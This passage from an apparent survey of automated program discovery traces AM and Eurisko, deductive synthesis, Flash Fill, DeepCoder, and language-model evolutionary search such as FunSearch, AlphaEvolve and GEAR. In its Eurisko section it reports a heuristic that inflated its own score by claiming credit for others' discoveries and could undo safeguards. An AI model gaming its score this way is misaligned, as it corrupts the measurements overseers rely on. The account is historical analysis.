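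Each remedy removed some bad candidates or made good ones easier to reach, but none indicated which changes were likely to matter for the task at hand. The changes were still chosen blindly, though they were more likely to succeed. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) contrasts these syntactic changes with those made by language models, which take account of what the code means when they edit it.

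### What living things have

An obvious objection is that biological evolution also relies on random mutations, yet it has not stalled. Bacteria in Richard Lenski's laboratory can still evolve after more than 75,000 generations. Evolution also produced humans, who have genes for about 20,000 proteins, from microbes that had genes for perhaps 500.

Koza asked biologists how that happened, and he liked to quote their answer, gene duplication. Copying errors often leave an organism with two copies of a gene. One copy keeps doing the original job, so the organism survives, and the other is free to change over many generations. Myoglobin and haemoglobin, two proteins that bind oxygen, probably arose this way. Koza modelled his operations for creating and copying subroutines on this process. According to Langdon, Koza argued more broadly that biology, like human engineering, reaches large scales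 by reusing existing designs, and that the field needed to return to the problem of scaling.

Copying the mechanism of duplication was not enough to get the same result. Langdon proposes that evolved programs should resemble a porous sponge instead of a deep tree, with many shallow parts, each close to the environment that tests it. Moving mutations towards the root of a deep tree wouldn't achieve this, because only a thin layer of code near the root would evolve, and the code beneath it could no longer adapt. In a sponge-like program, the fitness function could measure the effects of most changes, good or bad. The systems that stalled evaluated all their code by a single score at the root.

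## AM and Eurisko: discovery programs that ran out of finds

Some early systems used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide what to try next instead of changing their candidates blindly. In 1975, more than a decade before Koza began evolving programs, a Stanford doctoral student named Douglas Lenat wrote AM, which used heuristics like those a mathematician might use. AM started from ideas about sets, reached prime numbers within about an hour of computing, and then found little more. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also rewrite its heuristics, which makes it the closest historical precedent for an AI system that improves its own methods.

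### From sets to prime numbers

AM kept each concept in a frame, a record with labelled entries such as its definition, its examples and more general concepts. According to *Results* (1976), a chapter of Lenat's thesis, AM started with 115 concepts and 250 heuristics. Each concept had a worth score on a scale up to 1,000.

AM worked by carrying out tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or checking those examples for a pattern. Heuristics proposed the tasks and attached reasons to them, and AM calculated each task's priority from the reasons and the worth of the concepts involved. It kept the tasks on an agenda, worked on the one with the highest priority for up to about 30 seconds, and stored any new concepts and tasks that resulted. Other heuristics rated how interesting the results were.

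In its best run, AM found very few examples of two equal collections, so a heuristic loosened the definition of equality. One of the looser versions held whenever two collections were the same size. Another heuristic then replaced every element with the letter T, which turned every collection of three into TTT. Lenat renamed these rows of Ts "Numbers". Merging two rows is addition, and AM went on to derive multiplication and a number's divisors. It then sorted numbers by how many divisors they have. It found no numbers without divisors and only one number, 1, with a single divisor, so it lowered the worth of both groups. It raised the worth of the primes, which have exactly two divisors.

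*Evaluating AM* (1978), another chapter of the thesis, counts about 200 new concepts. Lenat thought a mathematician might have considered about 130 of them, and he rated two dozen of the 200, about one in eight, as significant. The other 70 or so were useless. One, for example, was an operation that tested whether two things were equal and then inserted the word "True" or "False" into a third. The better ideas included numbers with more divisors than any smaller number. These were new to Lenat, who worked out a small theory of them by hand before learning that Ramanujan had studied them in 1915.

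AM chose its own tasks in these runs, but Lenat still helped. He supplied efficient methods for finding square roots and divisors when AM's own were too slow, and he gave the results their familiar names. The names sometimes added meaning. According to the log of the best run, AM conjectured that every even number is a sum of primes, and Lenat renamed this "Goldbach's conjecture", which requires exactly two primes. Without that limit the statement is trivial, since 8 is 2 + 2 + 2 + 2. A footnote to a later step mentions two primes, so the log may be loosely worded.

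### Where AM ran dry

A typical run ended after about 200 tasks, when AM ran out of memory, but its performance had already begun to decline. *Evaluating AM* attributes this decline mainly to a shortage of heuristics. AM could create new concepts but not new rules for exploring them, so when it reached number theory it was still using rules that Lenat had written for sets and for concepts in general.

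Lenat also tested how much the scores mattered. When he gave all the starting concepts the same worth, major discoveries took about three times as long. Choosing at random among the top 20 tasks had a similar effect. When he made the worths equal, kept even the poorest tasks on the agenda, and picked among all of them at random, AM slowed by a factor of at least a hundred. So AM needed some guidance, but it didn't have to be finely tuned.

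The obvious next step was to treat heuristics as one more subject for AM to explore. Lenat began trying this in 1976, and the results were repeatedly terrible. He explained why in *EURISKO* (1983), and Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) developed the explanation into an argument about representation.

AM defined each concept by a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. The program for "set of sets" checks that a thing is a set and that each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives a definition of a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. John McCarthy had built Lisp on the foundations of mathematics, so many elementary concepts had definitions only a line or two long, and a small edit to one often gave another. In the cost model, *p* was high because Lisp happened to suit the subject.

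As AM ran, its definitions grew to half a page and fewer of its edits produced anything useful, much as happens when program trees are mutated. Editing heuristics worked less well from the start. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, some were over a page of Lisp, and Lisp was not especially suited to expressing good advice.

Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, objected that nobody had tested this explanation. He suspected that AM's operations for making concepts produced so many interesting ones that neither the heuristics nor the Lisp definitions mattered much. As evidence he cited Weimin Shen at Carnegie Mellon, who had applied a set of such operations by brute force, without editing any definitions, and obtained addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms. But Shen already knew what AM had found when he chose his operations. AM's log partly supports Dietterich.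 The step to "same size" came from changing a definition, but multiplication, squaring and divisors came from repeating, combining or inverting whole concepts. On either account, AM did well because interesting concepts lay close together in elementary mathematics.

### Heuristics that edit heuristics

Eurisko stored heuristics in the same kind of frame as any other concept, so one heuristic could examine, copy or change another. To make the changes meaningful, Lenat split the long IF and THEN parts into dozens of smaller slots, each for one type of condition or action, such as printing a result. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and edits began to produce useful heuristics again. Eurisko also had to keep adding new kinds of slot, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

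In one case, a heuristic changed an AND to an OR in the condition that determined when another heuristic might be relevant. The altered version was considered much more often but was useful no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One of these, a rule against replacing AND with OR in such conditions, became permanent.

Another new heuristic quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat eventually found that whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was an early case of a program exploiting its score, and hard to prevent because the heuristics could alter any safeguard he wrote. He finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the system could not change it. He had also let Eurisko edit its main control loop, hoping for improvements,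 but these edits always caused bugs.

In mathematics, Eurisko considered about 1,000 further concepts in 500 hours and kept 200 as interesting. Eleven of these were valuable heuristics, but Lenat reported no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, which AM had lacked. Eurisko did better at designing three-dimensional computer chips, where about one in 500 plausible candidates was an interesting device, although that search took over 10,000 hours of processor time.

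### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success came in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. The rules fill more than 100 pages. Each ship requires 50 choices with about ten options each, which gives about 10⁵⁰ possible designs.

Lenat, who had never played the game, entered 146 concepts from its rules by hand and gave Eurisko a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and turned the differences between winner and loser into design rules that guided later changes. Each battle took two to 30 minutes, so the 1,300 hours of processor time that Lenat reports would have allowed 2,600 to 39,000 battles.

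Eurisko's winning fleet in the 1981 national tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed about 15 of its ships and five of the opponent's 20. After five exchanges the opponent had none left. Many of the design's advantages came from loopholes in the rules. A hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people aboard ships that needed 99, and the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

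The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with very fast, unarmoured ships. Most of its general heuristics about the game still worked. One of them, to choose nearly extreme designs, quickly led to a ship that filled a key role in the new fleet. This is the best evidence that Eurisko learned something it could use on a changed problem.

Some outside evidence supports the story. Housman (1982) wrote in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* that "rocks" armed with nuclear missiles, rather than sleek destroyers, had won in the first year. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, posted by collins355 on a game publisher's forum, lists 75 such armoured asteroids. But Lenat also says that a similar, less extreme fleet came second in 1981, so at least one other entrant had found much the same idea.

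Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%. He said that the program had come up with all the innovative designs and that neither of them could have won alone. Lenat did much of the selection. After every 12 hours or so of computing, he went through the results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. The 60/40 split is only his estimate, since he did not report a run without his help.

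### Doubts about the published account

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM, Lenat's first program, as an example of a wider problem in which AI researchers built impressive programs without stating clearly how they worked. They found places where the description of AM in Lenat's thesis did not match the rules it listed. Lenat conceded most of the details. Some heuristics he had listed separately ran as a single piece of code, so by that count AM had about 150 rules rather than 243. He maintained that the control structure worked as he had described, and agreed that the field needed better reporting standards.

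*Evaluating AM* had already admitted that the program's heuristics were too interwoven for anyone to trace what each one contributed. It is therefore hard to say how much of AM's success came from general rules and how much from the knowledge of mathematics that Lenat had built into them. According to a later abstract from the University of Edinburgh, few researchers built on AM, and it was hard to replicate or extend.

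Ken Haase at MIT reimplemented parts of both programs and found a more specific fault. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, examined the heuristic that had turned collections into rows of Ts. AM used it only once, for the jump to numbers, which was AM's most impressive step. The heuristic recognised only a few simple changes to lists, such as reordering or adding elements, and a row of identical Ts gave it nothing further to work on. Haase concluded that a discovery program must be able to use the concepts it produces as material for the next round, which this heuristic could not do.

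### Knowledge or insight

Lenat later changed his mind about what had stopped his programs. In a 1987 paper with Edward Feigenbaum, which Dietterich quotes, he attributed the problem to the need to have "a massive fraction of consensus reality already in the machine", rather than to processor time or representation. By then he was working on Cyc, a project to enter common knowledge into a computer by hand.

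Eurisko came up again in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability. Hanson thought progress would be gradual and spread across many inventions, and he sided with Lenat. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM whose predictions were better* quotes Hanson as saying that Lenat's lesson from Eurisko was that "architecture is overrated" and that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. If so, a clever self-editing design would not improve rapidly, because it would still have to acquire a vast amount of knowledge piece by piece.

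Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite lesson in posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He argued that Eurisko stalled because its changes to itself were either blind or produced by simple rules, so each improvement led to too few others. In his view, an AI that understood its own design could choose much better changes, and its improvements might then build on each other quickly.

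Eurisko's record fits Yudkowsky's explanation of the stall better than Hanson's. Shortening the pieces of code made far more of the edits useful, although it added no facts about the everyday world. One of Eurisko's greatest successes was in a game where, as Lenat wrote in 1983, its lack of common sense helped because it had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like. Lenat and Hanson could fairly answer that a rulebook is a closed world and most subjects are not. But nobody tested whether Eurisko would go further with a large store of common knowledge. Language models have since acquired such knowledge from text, so Lenat may have been right that programs knew too little but wrong that people had to enter the knowledge by hand.

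The case for rapid self-improvement gets much less support. Eurisko could edit its own methods for years without improving rapidly, and it relied on Lenat to discard many of the bad edits. This is good evidence that access to its own code is not enough for a program to improve rapidly. Yudkowsky's prediction about a program with real insight into its design may still be correct, but it needs other evidence, because Eurisko never had that insight.

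## Program synthesis from logic and from examples

AM and Eurisko relied on Lenat to judge which of their discoveries were any good. In program synthesis, a computer can itself check candidate programs against a logical formula or a set of examples. It is still difficult to write a formula or choose examples that capture what the user wants, and to find a program that satisfies them.

### A program from a proof

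Manna and Waldinger (1980), in *A Deductive Approach To Program Synthesis*, treated writing a program as proving the theorem that for every allowed input there is an output with the required property. If the proof is constructive, meaning it shows how to find the output, a computer can turn it into a program. Some proofs don't show this. For instance, a proof may only derive a contradiction from the assumption that no such output exists.

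Suppose we want a program that returns the larger of two numbers, *x* and *y*. The output *z* has to satisfy three conditions: *z* ≥ *x*, *z* ≥ *y*, and either *z* = *x* or *z* = *y*. To prove that such a *z* always exists, we consider two cases. If *x* ≥ *y*, then *z* = *x* meets all three conditions. Otherwise *y* is larger, and *z* = *y* meets them. The split into cases becomes the program's test, and the *z* chosen in each case becomes its output, which gives "if *x* ≥ *y* then *x*, else *y*".

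Loops come from proofs by induction. For example, the largest number in a one-item list is that item. For a longer list, the proof assumes that we can already find the largest number in everything after the first item. The answer is then the larger of that number and the first item. The resulting program calls itself on shorter and shorter lists.

A program made this way needs no testing against its specification, because the proof covers every input. But the specification can still be wrong. If we had left out the third condition, |*x*| + |*y*| would have been an acceptable answer, with an equally valid proof.

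Finding the proof is the hard part, because many rules apply at every step and the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. In *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, Rich and Waters (1992) judged that no deductive system of the time could prove theorems complex enough for programs of realistic size. Most systems relied on the user for advice instead, but people who want to avoid programming probably want to avoid theorem proving too. The logic also does not favor fast programs over slow ones.

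### Synthesis with an expert at the controls

KIDS, which the Kestrel Institute in California ran from 1987 to 2001, shows what the approach could achieve with a skilled user. The user first wrote a domain theory (a set of definitions and laws about the subject) and then a specification based on it. The user then chose high-level steps from a menu, such as "design a divide-and-conquer algorithm", and KIDS worked out the details while keeping the program correct.

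*KIDS* (Smith, 1990) demonstrates this on the problem of placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The user made 16 high-level decisions, which set off hundreds of small rewriting steps. The first version of the program took about an hour to find all 92 solutions, and the final version took under a second. The derivation took about 15 minutes, not counting time spent on the domain theory.

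KIDS also produced programs of practical value. *Toward Practical Applications of Software Synthesis* (Smith and Green, 1996) reports that by 1996 KIDS had derived over 70 algorithms, including schedulers for US military transport. One scheduler took one to three minutes on a plan with about 10,000 movement records. Smith and Green estimated that this was about 25 times as fast as one tool the military used and over 250 times as fast as another. These ratios are rough, because they had no direct access to the older tools and relied on reported times from different machines. Still, those limitations would be unlikely to account for a gap between minutes and many hours. Much of the speed came from tests that KIDS derived from the specification, which ruled out bad schedules so early that the program often never had to backtrack.

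In the same project, the human effort went into developing the domain theory. For another scheduler, which assigned cargo aircraft in the Pacific, the developers had to add crew duty hours, ground crews and parking space before the schedules could be flown. They repeatedly watched Air Force staff use the program, revised the domain theory and generated new code, a process that Smith and Green found slow but essential.

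### Saying what you want

In *Automatic Programming*, Rich and Waters (1988) criticized what they called the "cocktail party" description of the field, in which a user writes a brief requirement and a machine that knows only about programming turns it into an efficient program. They argued that a real requirement can't be complete at the start, because customers don't yet know exactly what they want.

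Their later overview uses a cash machine as an example. It is easy to say that the customer inserts a card, enters a password, picks an account and receives money. A complete requirement would also cover every screen, protection against fraud by bank staff, the response time, and how to handle each possible error in the machine, the central computer and the lines between them. A human programmer fills in most of this from knowledge of banking and a willingness to do what the customer meant.

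Even a tiny program can be hard to specify. Rich and Waters consider one that reads an octal (base 8) number from a string and returns its value, or −1 if the string is not a valid number. The program takes 17 lines of Pascal. The logical specification is a little shorter but much harder to read, and they remark that it is far from obvious that the specification guarantees the right value. An English description takes two sentences but leaves open whether the number may have a sign and what happens if it is too large. If the user later decides to allow negative numbers, the specification has to change, because −1 is then a valid value and can no longer signal an error.

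The best reply is that some results are much easier to specify than to achieve. A sorting program must return the same items it received, each the same number of times, in order. This specifies the result completely without giving a method for sorting a million items quickly. Smith suggested that the value of a system like KIDS depends on how much more information the program contains than the specification. The difference is large for the queens problem, but there may be hardly any for software that prints reports.

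This reply works for algorithms, which KIDS was good at, but it doesn't defend the cocktail party description. A cash machine has many small requirements and few deep algorithms, so most of the work is deciding what it should do. A better theorem prover would have helped with the schedulers' speed, but the developers would still have had to learn about parking space some other way.

### Counting programs

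Examples are much easier to write than formulas, and researchers were already working on synthesis from examples in the 1970s. But the number of programs a computer might have to try grows exponentially with program length. If a program has *n* steps and each step can be any of *b* operations, there are *bⁿ* possible programs. With 20 operations, there are 3.2 million possible programs of five steps and about 10¹³ of ten.

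A computer that tests a million programs a second needs about three seconds to test every five-step program, about four months for ten steps, and about a million years for fifteen. Reducing *b*, the number of operations to choose from at each step, helps far more than a faster computer. With five operations instead of 20, there are about ten million ten-step programs, which take ten seconds to test.

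A second problem is that many programs usually fit the same examples. Rich and Waters list six examples for the octal program, such as "132" giving 90 and "2.6" giving −1. Someone who saw only these six would have to guess that the numbers are octal, and would learn nothing about plus signs or letters. Rich and Waters concluded that programming by example was of only theoretical interest, except when combined with other specifications or used in narrow domains where the possible programs were already highly restricted.

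### Flash Fill

Gulwani's (2011) work in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* began with online help forums for Microsoft Excel, where many users were struggling to rearrange text. Most of them explained what they wanted by giving examples. In one thread, an expert needed three attempts to write a program that extracted a 12-character code from lines of untidy text, because each earlier program worked on the rows the user had shown but failed on another.

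Gulwani designed a small language for such tasks. A program in it joins fixed pieces of text with pieces copied from the input. It locates each copied piece by its position or by the text on either side, such as "from the first number to the end". It can also repeat a step, for instance to turn "International Business Machines" into "IBM", and treat different formats differently. Gulwani left out some common kinds of text pattern, including patterns that offer alternatives, because they would have made the search too slow.

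The small language also let the system avoid testing programs one at a time. There are 512 ways to cut a ten-character output into consecutive pieces, but only 55 different pieces. The system works out once how each piece could have come from the input, and stores the results in a graph that compactly represents a huge number of programs, each as a path. When the user adds a second example, the system keeps only the programs that fit both examples, and it prefers simpler ones.

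On more than 100 tasks from the forums and the Excel team, the system took under 0.1 seconds on average and never needed more than four rounds of examples. Gulwani found no case where the system failed to learn a task that the language could express, but the language could not express several tasks, such as turning a date into a day of the week. The resulting feature, Flash Fill, came with Excel 2013, and Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe it as a first mass-market product of this kind of research.

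One of Gulwani's success stories shows how loosely examples specify a program. A colleague had a list of web links with their visitor numbers and wanted only the numbers for links to a "pictures" folder. The system produced the right column, but its program identified the links by counting slashes instead of looking for the word "pictures". This worked because only the links to pictures in that spreadsheet had exactly six slashes. The program met the specification and served the user's purpose, but it might have failed without warning on a different list.

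As a partial safeguard, the system could take every program that fitted the examples, run it on the remaining rows, and highlight any row where the programs disagreed so that the user could check it. This works only if the intended program is among them, and a program that looked for "pictures" was not, because that word was not one of the language's building blocks.

### DeepCoder

Flash Fill started afresh on every task. Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016) designed *DeepCoder* to learn from earlier problems where to look first. Its programming language had 34 building blocks for handling lists of numbers, such as sorting a list, keeping only the negative numbers or multiplying by four. They generated many programs in this language, ran them to get input-output examples, and trained a neural network to predict from the examples which building blocks a program contained.

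Examples often make it possible to predict which building blocks a program uses. If the outputs are all negative, all multiples of four and in descending order, the program probably filters, multiplies and sorts. A conventional search then tries programs made only from the likeliest building blocks, and adds the next likeliest if it fails. A wrong prediction therefore slows the search but doesn't stop it. With *b* building blocks there are *bⁿ* possible *n*-step programs, so using ten blocks instead of 34 makes a five-step search about 450 times smaller.

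The table shows how much time per program this search needed to solve a given share of the 500 three-step test programs. Without the network, the search relied on how common each building block was overall.

| Share solved | Without the network | With the network | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 ms | 1.3 ms | 62 times |
| 40% | 335 ms | 6.1 ms | 55 times |
| 60% | 861 ms | 27 ms | 32 times |

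The network helped less when the target included harder programs. There were about two million three-step programs and about 10¹⁰ five-step ones, so each extra step multiplied the search by about 70. A 62-fold speed-up therefore lets the search reach programs roughly one step longer in the same time. This estimate may be a little low, because a good prediction saves time at every step and so saves more on longer programs. Balog and colleagues reported speed-ups of ten to a thousand times across all the search methods they tried, but the system could still solve only the simplest problems from programming contests. Its language had no general loops and could not express many contest problems.

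The designers of these systems made them more capable within a subject by making them less general. Flash Fill could search an enormous set of programs in a tenth of a second because all of them rearranged text. DeepCoder's predictions were useful because it had only 34 things to predict. KIDS kept a broad language, but its users had to supply a theory of each new subject and guide the search. Anyone who wanted a program outside the chosen domain had to design another language or write another theory themselves, since none of the systems did this for them.

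### What language models changed

Balog and colleagues hoped to train DeepCoder on programs from models that could generate realistic source code, and to give it descriptions of problems in ordinary language. Language models trained on human code provided both capabilities, and in a general-purpose language such as Python. There are far more possible Python programs than DeepCoder programs, but a language model mostly generates code like the code people write instead of trying every program in order, so the *bⁿ* count no longer gives a useful estimate of the computation needed. This is why GPT-4o could reverse the long words in a sentence at the first attempt.

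Deductive synthesis has also benefited from language models, which can propose a program together with a proof for a conventional checker to accept or reject. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested this on thousands of formal specifications. Between them, the models solved 82.2% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, 44.2% in Verus, which verifies Rust code, and 26.8% in Lean, a language used mainly for mathematical proofs. Progress has been fast. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best score on an older test, in which a model restores missing proof hints to Dafny programs, rose from about 68% to about 89%. The search for proofs limited earlier systems to small theorems, but it is now a smaller obstacle.

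Language models have only partly removed the difficulty of writing specifications. A user can now give a brief, vague request and get a working program, much as in the cocktail party description. Rich and Waters thought such a system would need to be an expert in every field of application, and in 1992 they saw no hint that AI was close to providing one. Language models contain enough knowledge of banking to fill in most of what a request for a cash machine leaves out. But the details they fill in may not match what the particular user wants, and the user may not notice.

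*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. Most people would expect 1, 2, 3, 4, and a language model typically writes code that returns this. A user who wanted to drop every number that appears more than once would expect 1, 3, 4. Each program is correct under one reading of the request, so checking the code can't determine which one the user wanted.

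A language model can turn the request into a formal specification, but someone still has to check the specification. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4 wrote for a program to find the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automated test found the mistake by changing correct outputs into wrong ones and checking whether the specification still accepted them. Such a test needs correct outputs to start from, and only the user can ultimately say which outputs are correct. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) instead translates the formal version back into English and has language models compare it with the original, clause by clause. This should catch omissions, but if the original is ambiguous,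 the models may well misread it the same way both times.

The most promising remedy resembles Flash Fill's highlighted rows. A system called TiCoder has a language model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers that Lahiri reports, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the questions were easy to answer, and each answer ruled out programs the user didn't want.

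Generating programs quickly also helps when users discover requirements only while building. Rich and Waters expected the real requirement to emerge from prototypes, and a user can now see several prototypes in an afternoon. This works well when people can recognize the right answer, as with a list of numbers, but less well when they can't judge a result by looking at it, which is common in research.

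## Language models as the source of new candidates

Genetic programming ran into trouble because most random changes broke small programs and had no effect on large ones. A language model's edits usually run and usually have a recognizable purpose, because its training text includes a vast amount of human code and many of the corrections people made to it. In the cost model, this should raise *p*, the chance that a trial finds an improvement. Researchers have tested how much language models help, and some of the results are weaker than these systems' best-known discoveries would suggest.

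### Several bugs at once

In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman, Gordon and colleagues put one or more bugs into short Python programs and measured how often random mutation and a language model repaired them. One program found the parity of four bits (whether the number of 1s is odd or even), and another calculated a quadratic function. The model was tiny by today's standards, with 300 million adjustable values. It wrote its changes as diffs, the format programmers use to record edits to existing code.

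On the quadratic function, random mutation succeeded less often with two bugs than with one, while the model did equally well in both cases. If a random change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fixing each bug, it has about a 1 in a million chance of fixing both. The model's corrections aren't independent, because once the rest of the code makes it clear that the function is a quadratic, both mistakes stand out.

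The same multiplication made goals without partial credit hopeless for random search. But if programmers often make the required changes together, a model might propose all of them once in a hundred attempts. How much this shortens the search depends on how common the combination is in the model's training data. Parity and quadratics are standard exercises, so that data probably included correct versions of both.

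The main experiment's results are harder to attribute to memorization. Lehman and colleagues used their model as the mutation step in an evolutionary search for two-dimensional walking robots, each described by a Python program. The search produced hundreds of thousands of working programs, although the original model's training data did not include this kind of robot.

Locality also matters less when the model can choose an edit for its likely effect. AM had a similar advantage for a while, because small edits to Lisp happened to produce sensible mathematics. A language model has some of that advantage in any subject that people have written a lot of code about.

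### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind used this kind of variation to look for new mathematics in FunSearch (2023). The system repeats four steps:

1. It takes a couple of high-scoring programs from a database and puts them in a prompt, ordered by score.
2. A language model writes the next version.
3. An evaluator runs the new program and rejects it if it crashes or breaks the rules of the problem.
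4. If the program is valid, it goes into the database with its score.

One of FunSearch's targets was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. FunSearch evolved a short function that gives each point a priority, and a fixed program then added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. In eight dimensions this produced a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. As with NASA's antenna, the search evolved instructions for building the object rather than the object itself, but here a language model wrote the changes.

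FunSearch divides its database into islands, which are populations that evolve separately. It periodically clears out the weakest islands and restarts them with programs from the better ones, so that one early success doesn't take over the whole database. It still needed many trials. *The Little Scientist* (Travis Smith, 2026) cites two million programs for a single instance of a related problem, at a computing cost of $800 to $1,400. Each program cost less than a tenth of a cent, so the search was affordable even with a very low *p*.

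AlphaEvolve (2025), its successor, runs the same loop on much larger pieces of code, including whole codebases in several programming languages, and can try to improve several scores at once. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel, a small and heavily used routine, by 23%, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. Those figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. According to Smith, it set new records on about a fifth of more than 50 mathematical problems.

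The loop can also work on a small scale. *The Kalman Evolve* (Saketos and Xiao, 2026) applies it to the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. The filter predicts the object's position, then corrects the prediction in proportion to how far it is from the next measurement. Earlier tools tune the numbers in that correction. Saketos and Xiao proved that in idealized radar and LiDAR tracking, no choice of numbers gives the best possible estimate, so the form of the rule has to change.

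A 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model generated new algorithms from a description of the problem and two existing algorithms at a time. Four islands each ran ten rounds per cycle for 20 cycles, or 800 rounds in total. On the radar benchmarks, the best algorithms had 0.4% less error than a well-tuned filter in the simplest case and 12% less in the most realistic one. Random mutation can also change the form of an algorithm, but it would have been unlikely to produce these improvements in 800 rounds.

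### Searching for a better way to search

In AlphaEvolve, people decide in advance how the system picks earlier programs and how much it asks the model to change them. In *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites that strategy during the run. EvoX uses one strategy for a fixed number of trials, *W*, and measures the gain, Δ, in the best score. If Δ is too small, the model writes a new strategy, using a record of earlier strategies and a summary of the current population of programs. EvoX rates each strategy by Δ log(1 + *s*)/√*W*, where *s* is the best score at the start, so the same gain counts for more when the starting score is higher.

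Changing the strategy helps when small refinements stop improving the results. One task was to assign AI models to processors. A simple rule gives each model to the least busy processor, but refining that rule soon stops helping. Further progress required a different program that treated the task as a packing problem. With 100 trials per problem, EvoX reached a median score of 75.5 on 172 competitive programming problems, compared with 56.2 for the best of the other open systems.

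*GEAR* (Jeddi, Le and colleagues, 2026) changes Karpathy's autoresearch in a similar way. It keeps several programs rather than only the current best one. Some of them use less memory or take an unusual approach, and each has notes on what was tried. The agent can edit one program or perform a crossover, transplanting an idea from one program into another. It can adapt the idea to the code around it, whereas in genetic programming a transplanted branch could land anywhere.

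They ran autoresearch and three versions of GEAR for 100 five-minute experiments each.

| System | How it chooses programs to build on | Final bits per byte (lower is better) | Gain in the last 50 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Always the current best | 0.98232 | 0 |
| GEAR-Prompt | Agent follows written instructions | 0.98001 | 0.00403 |
| GEAR-Fixed | Fixed program | 0.97914 | 0.00603 |
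| GEAR-Evolve | Program that the agent can edit | 0.97658 | 0.00516 |

GEAR-Evolve shows why keeping a failed change can be useful. In its second experiment, the agent added a ninth layer to the neural network, which made the score worse, but GEAR kept that version. The agent later found that it could improve the score by halving the batch size, the amount of text the network processes between updates. When it returned to the ninth layer in experiment 37, the change worked. The agent then added a tenth layer, and by experiment 40 the run had passed autoresearch's final score. Autoresearch had also made nine layers work, but it failed twice with ten. Lenski's digital organisms also sometimes reached EQU by way of a harmful mutation.

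The agent in GEAR-Evolve also made six edits to the program that ran the search. Each fixed a specific fault, such as a suggestion to cross a program with its own parent. Eurisko only introduced bugs when it edited its main loop, so these edits are a real advance in the quality of self-modification. But they were small repairs, and much of the lead came from the early discovery about batch size, which had little to do with them. Jeddi and colleagues also ran each version only once, so luck may explain part of the ranking.

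### A genetic algorithm on the same representation

These experiments don't separate the effect of the model from the effect of a good representation. A comparison in *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues, June 2026) comes closer. The search was for quantum error-correcting codes, which store *k* logical qubits, the ones that hold useful information, in a larger number *n* of fragile physical qubits. A code's distance *d* is the smallest number of physical errors that can corrupt the information without being detected. A good code needs both a high *k* and a high *d*, and the standard figure of merit is *kd*²/*n*.

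The language models evolved Python programs that generate codes for many grid sizes, or lattices. For comparison, a genetic algorithm made random changes to the same kind of program, such as altering a number or copying a block. Cruz-Benito and colleagues added up the highest *k* found on each of eight lattices.

| Method | Candidate codes evaluated | Total of the highest *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 80,000 | 299 |
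| Genetic algorithm on the codes themselves | 80,000 | 703 |
| Genetic algorithm on programs | 14,000 | 1,037 |
| Language model on programs | 213,000 | 704 |

The genetic algorithm on programs had by far the highest total on this measure, but every code counted in that total had a distance of two or less, which is too low to correct one error. The language model's search produced codes with distances of up to 12 and a figure of merit of up to 8.0, or 12.0 if we count a code that was two copies of a known one. The genetic algorithm that worked directly on codes found some usable codes on two lattices where the model's programs failed, but those codes had a figure of merit of at most 4.0.

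The genetic algorithm on programs received no feedback about distance. The language model did, although the estimates were up to 12 times too high, and its hand-written starting program already contained the pattern that its best codes share. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the model, unlike the genetic algorithm, understood what a good code needs.

The clearest lesson is that random changes can still work very well when the representation suits the score. When the genetic algorithm searched over programs that generate codes instead of individual codes, its total rose from 703 to 1,037 with less than a fifth of the evaluations.

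The model made one kind of change that the genetic algorithm could not. After feedback showed that the code with the highest *k* kept its two variables apart, the model wrote a new strategy for generating codes of that type, and its score rose by 40%. The edit was purposeful, but it led to a family of codes that mathematicians already knew, and none of the codes found in that family had a distance above four.

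### The scientific method against fresh attempts

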